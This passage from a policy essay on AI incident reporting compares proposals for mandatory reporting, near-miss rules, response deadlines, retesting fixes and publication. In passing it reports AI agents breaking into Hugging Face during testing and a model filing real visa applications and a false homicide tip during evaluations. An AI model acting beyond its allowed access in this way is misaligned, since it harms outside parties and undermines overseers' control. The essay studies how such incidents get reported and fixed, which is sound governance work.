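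Reporting laws had most of their effect once an incident was already known. The EU's reporting duty probably explains why OpenAI notified the AI Office, even though it was uncertain whether the law required it to. The office could then use its powers to ask for more than OpenAI had offered. California's law seems to have produced no report on any of the incidents, although the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face case. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a review of how California is putting SB 53 into practice, lists making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents as one of the remaining tasks.

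There is less evidence of repairs to the systems that failed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic has revised how it tests models. This could fix the root cause if the new process reliably keeps models away from real websites. Anthropic made the change after it had reported itself and the White House had publicly demanded safeguards, so the order of events can't show which mattered more. No outside investigator is known to have tested whether the new process works.

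## What the evidence implies for the design of incident reporting

Anthropic decided for itself how to fix its testing process, and no law seems to have required anyone to check the result. Current reporting laws mostly specify what a company must tell the government and how soon. Legislators who want reports to lead to fixes also have to decide who must respond to a report, who checks the fix and when the public finds out.

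*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes one national framework. Companies would have to report certain incidents and could volunteer others, while the public, journalists and watchdog groups could report any harm they saw. Zaheed Kara's September 2026 brief for GovAI focuses on the most powerful models and proposes extending the law to developers' own tests. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, compares nine US industries and finds that reporting meant for learning and reporting meant for holding companies to account often need opposite rules, so a government that wants both may have to build two systems.

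Abraham and colleagues draw on public health to propose reporting deadlines that depend on severity and the collection of figures on how widely people use each system. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) would start by requiring reports for a short list of severe events and keeping reports of milder ones voluntary.

| Proposal | Who must report | Near misses | Who investigates or checks |
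|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Frase | Companies, for listed incidents | Added in a later CSET paper | A new independent agency |
| GovAI | Developers of the most powerful models | Compulsory | Independent investigators, for serious cases |
| Wei and Heim | Depends on the system's purpose | Usually voluntary, never punished | Preferably not the regulator, if the aim is learning |
| Abraham and colleagues | Companies, for all types of incident | Rewarded with legal protection or credit | Outside databases cross-check companies' reports |
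| Gailmard and colleagues | Core developers, for severe events | Voluntary at first | Existing agencies, with academic help |

### Who may report

Voluntary schemes attract few organisations. NASA runs a confidential scheme for US railways modelled on its aviation one, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 rail companies joined. In New York, a compulsory state system recorded 11,028 adverse events in hospitals between 1998 and 2003. A national voluntary system collected 176 from the state over a similar period, according to an analysis that Dixon and Frase cite. The voluntary system covered only events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, which may explain part of the 63-fold gap but probably not all of it.

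Dixon and Frase point out that NHTSA investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance from 2016 to 2021, then recorded 522 crashes in under two years once it ordered companies to report them. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the order, because the first figure counts investigations, while the second counts reports and includes more kinds of automation.

Requiring companies to report incidents may also make them more careful. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari, who found that complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. The wording of the law mattered too. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Lawyers are already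 arguing over similar wording in California's AI law.

Requiring companies to report incidents still leaves out whatever they don't know. Wei and Heim describe how farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state governments all supply information about pesticide injuries, because none of them sees the whole chain of events. Similarly, in the homework chatbot case, the mother knows what the chatbot told her son, the developer knows which version of the model he used, and a doctor may know that he became ill. This is a good reason to accept reports from all three, with a different form for each.

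The main drawback of incident reporting is the work of sorting reports. Ordinary product complaints can hide the dangerous cases, and separate systems can duplicate one another. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them. A single entry point that forwards reports would avoid some of this duplication.

ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) proposes a purely voluntary federal hub, which would probably receive many reports from users and few from companies. Most governments have done less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious incidents, and confirmed in 78 cases that no such provision existed.

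### Whether near misses count

GovAI proposes requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. This rule would clearly have covered the incident in which agents broke into Hugging Face, and probably the one in which a model filed visa applications, both of which happened during testing.

Nobody knows how many reports a near-miss reporting system would produce. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody, or about 4.5 harmless incidents for each harmful one. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. A regulator that hears of 100 harmful AI incidents a year could therefore expect between about 450 and 30,000 near misses. If each report took an hour to read, 30,000 would occupy about 18 full-time staff. A national regulator could afford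 that, but AI agents can fail thousands of times in an afternoon, so the true ratio of near misses to harmful incidents could be much higher.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) offers a narrower test. It would justify a report before anyone confirms harm when three conditions hold together:

- there is little time left to intervene;
- severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does;
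- no single organisation can see both the danger and its result.

If a chatbot gives a user detailed help with a biological weapon, the developer can read the conversation but can't see what the user does next. A law that requires reports only after confirmed harm would not make the developer report while it could still help. A sensible compromise would make reports compulsory in cases like this and voluntary for other near misses. Wei and Heim find agreement among researchers that nobody should face punishment for reporting their own near miss.

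### Whether the recipient must answer

Abraham and colleagues suggest that companies report the most severe incidents within 24 hours and the least severe within 15 days. A company can't explain the cause within a day, so Sidhu and colleagues propose linked initial, follow-up and final reports. The receiving body would give each case a number and record the time automatically, and reporters would mark each fact as known, estimated or unknown.

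These deadlines control how fast the government learns about a fault. A company could report within 24 hours and still leave the fault unfixed for a year. A deadline for whoever has to act on the report matters more for repairs, but most of the proposals contain little about one.

The available evidence favours setting a deadline for responding to incident reports. About 84% of the fixes for Project Zero's reports came within its 90-day deadline. NASA's aviation alerts have no such deadline, and at most 42% drew any reply over ten years. Software flaws and confusing taxiway markings are very different problems, so the deadline can't explain the whole difference. Replies also affect whether people keep reporting. According to Wei and Heim, some rail companies left NASA's scheme because they thought it was ineffective.

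A deadline for responding can also produce empty answers. "We take safety seriously and are looking into it" would satisfy a badly written rule. The recipient of a report should have to choose one of four replies: fixed, contained, rejected with reasons, or still under investigation with a new date. A Brazilian rule for the courts comes fairly close to joining the duties to report and respond, since it requires people to report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours and provides for corrective actions.

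### Whether anyone checks the fix

GovAI recommends that developers write plans to fix failures, and that someone follow up to make sure the developers carry them out. The cases of Facebook's housing adverts and Microsoft's blocked prompts strongly support this, since both companies announced changes that failed when outsiders tested them again.

The form should have separate boxes for the date of containment and the date of the root-cause fix. It should also name the test the company used to check the fix. For the homework chatbot, a tester might run 200 conversations about dieting. If none produced dangerous advice, the failure rate for conversations of that kind would probably be below 1.5%. The tester should repeat the test a few months later and after each major update, because a new version of the model can bring the fault back.

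Counting incidents after a fix is a weaker check than retesting. New York used its hospital reports to write new rules against operating on the wrong patient or body part, and Dixon and Frase note that such errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. A drop that small could easily be chance. Retesting costs more, so regulators would have to reserve it for serious faults or retest only a random sample of the rest.

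### When a report becomes public

Publication puts pressure on whoever has to fix the fault, but it may also frighten off the people who report faults. A small model shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose publication multiplies the chance that each report leads to a fix by *m*, and that only a share *k* of the reports still come in. Publication produces more fixes than confidentiality if

k × m > 1

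If publication doubles the chance that a report leads to a fix, a public system can lose up to half its reports before a confidential one would produce more fixes. If publication raises the chance by only a quarter, that limit falls to a fifth.

The table applies this to a system that would receive 400 reports in confidence and fix the problem in a tenth of them. All the figures are invented.

| Rule | Chance of a fix | Fixes if reporters are fairly confident | Fixes if reporters are frightened |
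|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential | 10% | 40 (400 reports) | 40 (400 reports) |
| Published at once, with names | 25% | 60 (240 reports) | 25 (100 reports) |
| Published without the company's name | 12% | 45 (375 reports) | 42 (350 reports) |
| Published after 90 days, naming only the company | 20% | 64 (320 reports) | 48 (240 reports) |

With these numbers, immediate publication produces more fixes than confidentiality if at least 161 people still report. Delayed publication does best in both columns, because the company has a deadline and the reporter stays anonymous. But this depends on reporters trusting the delayed system. If only 150 people were willing to use it, it would produce 30 fixes, fewer than confidentiality would.

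Removing the company's name from an incident report gives good protection to whoever filed it but puts little pressure on the company to fix the problem. Competitors can still learn from the report. However, so few companies develop powerful models that readers may guess the name from the details.

A value of *m* around 2.5 is possible. In the Russian study, widely covered decisions were about 2.7 times as likely to be reversed, and in the software study, publication multiplied the rate of patching by 2.37. However, neither study concerned AI, and the Russian figure partly reflects which stories editors chose. There is less evidence on *k*. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports. The survey measured only what doctors said they would do, so it can't be used to estimate how many reports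 publication would deter.

The possible benefit of publication also depends on how often the recipient already fixes reported problems, and it is greatest where the recipient ignores nearly all reports. If a recipient already fixes 80% of the problems reported confidentially, publication can raise that to 100% at most, a gain of one quarter, so a moderate drop in the number of reports would mean fewer fixes overall.

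It also makes sense to treat companies and individuals differently. A company under a legal duty has to report whether or not it likes publicity, so its *k* should stay close to one if someone enforces the duty. An employee can stay quiet. Suppose companies and individuals each file 200 of the 400 reports, and publication would stop a tenth of the companies' reports and four fifths of the individuals'. Publishing everything would then yield 55 fixes, while publishing the companies' reports and keeping the individuals' confidential would yield 65.

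Gailmard and colleagues surveyed 11 reporting systems and found that all give the public some access to data. The FDA's database of drug reactions is a useful precedent because it is open to researchers, while the law shields health workers who report voluntarily. RADAR, a partnership of academics, used such records to identify harmful reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants faster than the FDA did alone.

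The model leaves out some drawbacks of publication. It counts every fix equally, although the employees most afraid to report may know about the worst faults. Wei and Heim warn that companies expecting lawsuits may keep fewer records, which would make later investigations harder. Some reports, such as one describing a working attack on biological safeguards, should stay secret until a fix exists.

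### What protection reporters get

Companies and their employees need different protection, because an engineer mainly fears losing her job, while a company fears fines and lawsuits. GovAI wants governments to pilot safe harbours, which limit the penalties for companies that report early and candidly. Gailmard and colleagues would deny this protection in cases of wilful negligence or misconduct.

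Granting companies immunity for harm they report is risky, because a company could claim it after reporting a fault it has known about for months. Protecting only the report would be safer. A regulator couldn't use the report as evidence, but it could still act on logs or testimony obtained separately, and victims could still sue. Companies would prefer the wider immunity, and some would report less without it.

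IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a deposit that developers would pay before joining a voluntary scheme and get back gradually for taking part in good faith. For example, a developer might deposit $10 million and recover $2 million a year. This would give a company a reason to stay in the scheme after an embarrassing incident, but someone has to judge whether it is acting in good faith, and the money would matter little to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

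The railways found that copying aviation's legal protections was not enough, and it won't be enough for AI either. Wei and Heim note that labour unions help run some aviation reporting schemes, and that the AI industry has almost no unions. Competition also discourages AI companies from sharing technical details.

### Who investigates

Dixon and Frase want an independent agency like the NTSB to investigate significant AI incidents. They also want developers to build in a kind of flight recorder that saves a snapshot of the model and its surroundings when an incident happens. GovAI proposes specifying which data developers must preserve. It also asks for more reliable ways to trace an agent to its owner, which might have identified OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face sooner.

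An investigator without regulatory powers has some advantages. Wei and Heim find that people trust such bodies more, and that regulators may avoid asking for reports that would make their own work look bad. The FAA's failure to use its data on close calls near Washington fits this concern. But the FAA was free to reject the NTSB's advice. The best arrangement is probably an investigator that can demand records and publish its findings, and a separate regulator that must respond publicly to those findings by a set date.

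Expertise would be expensive. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, when Amazon alone was investing $4 billion in Anthropic. A small agency could investigate a few incidents a year and leave the rest to companies, with occasional checks. In Britain, Shaffer Shane recommended that the government's technology department build its own capacity to investigate incidents, perhaps starting with a pilot database. This would be quicker than founding an agency, though a department that also promotes the AI industry may investigate less independently.

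### Journalists as users of official records

Reporters can put pressure on a company with records that only a regulator could have collected. In June 2023 the *Washington Post* used NHTSA's data to count 736 crashes since 2019 involving Tesla's Autopilot, a figure that Dixon and Frase include among their examples of AI incidents. NHTSA was already investigating Autopilot, but the newspaper showed readers how large the problem was. It could hardly have done so before 2021, because companies had no general duty to report these crashes until then.

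Official records also correct the impression that news coverage gives. Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database's record of self-driving incidents with the collision reports that California requires. Between 2019 and early 2025, the database showed at most four incidents in any month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The two monthly series had a correlation of 0.123, so one accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the other. The database's raw count showed no improvement over time. When Abraham and colleagues divided it by miles driven, the rate seemed to fall, though the trend could be chance.

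Journalists also use unofficial databases, with less certain results. In 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* ran a story whose headline described the post as a study. Abraham and colleagues see this as a sign that the public wants such judgements and that they must be made with care. Because the database draws heavily on news, the newspaper was partly reporting on earlier news stories. A story about a general trend also puts little pressure on any one company. The Rock 'n Play article, which used official data that named the product, was far more effective.

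To help reporters in the same way, official AI records need to name the company and the product, describe what happened and give some measure of how much the product is used. California's planned annual summaries will be anonymous, so reporters will learn that incidents occurred but probably not which companies to contact.

### What a reporting system should publish

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly on whether they have published official records since 2024 of how they received or handled specific AI incidents. That is a reasonable minimum. Comparing formal reporting with the press requires more detail:

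| Measure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Reports received, by source and severity | A fall may mean that people have stopped reporting |
| Share answered, contained and fixed at the root within 30, 90 and 180 days | Slow cases stay in the count |
| Dates of the first press inquiry and first article | These show which fixes came before any press contact |
| Share of fixes that pass a retest after six months | A quick block may not last |
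| Reports rejected, with reasons | A high rate may mean poor reports or a dismissive company |
| Number of users, conversations or miles | More incidents may only reflect more use |

The share of cases fixed within a set number of days is a safer measure than the average time to a fix, because the average leaves out cases that are still open, as it did with Project Zero's reports.

To compare formal reporting with press exposure, a researcher would take faults of similar severity and check whether the company fixed each one within 30, 90 or 180 days of the formal report or of the first call from a journalist. The researcher would need to group faults that went through both routes separately and record which contact came first. The company's press office knows when a journalist first called, so a regulator could get the date by adding one question to the follow-up form.
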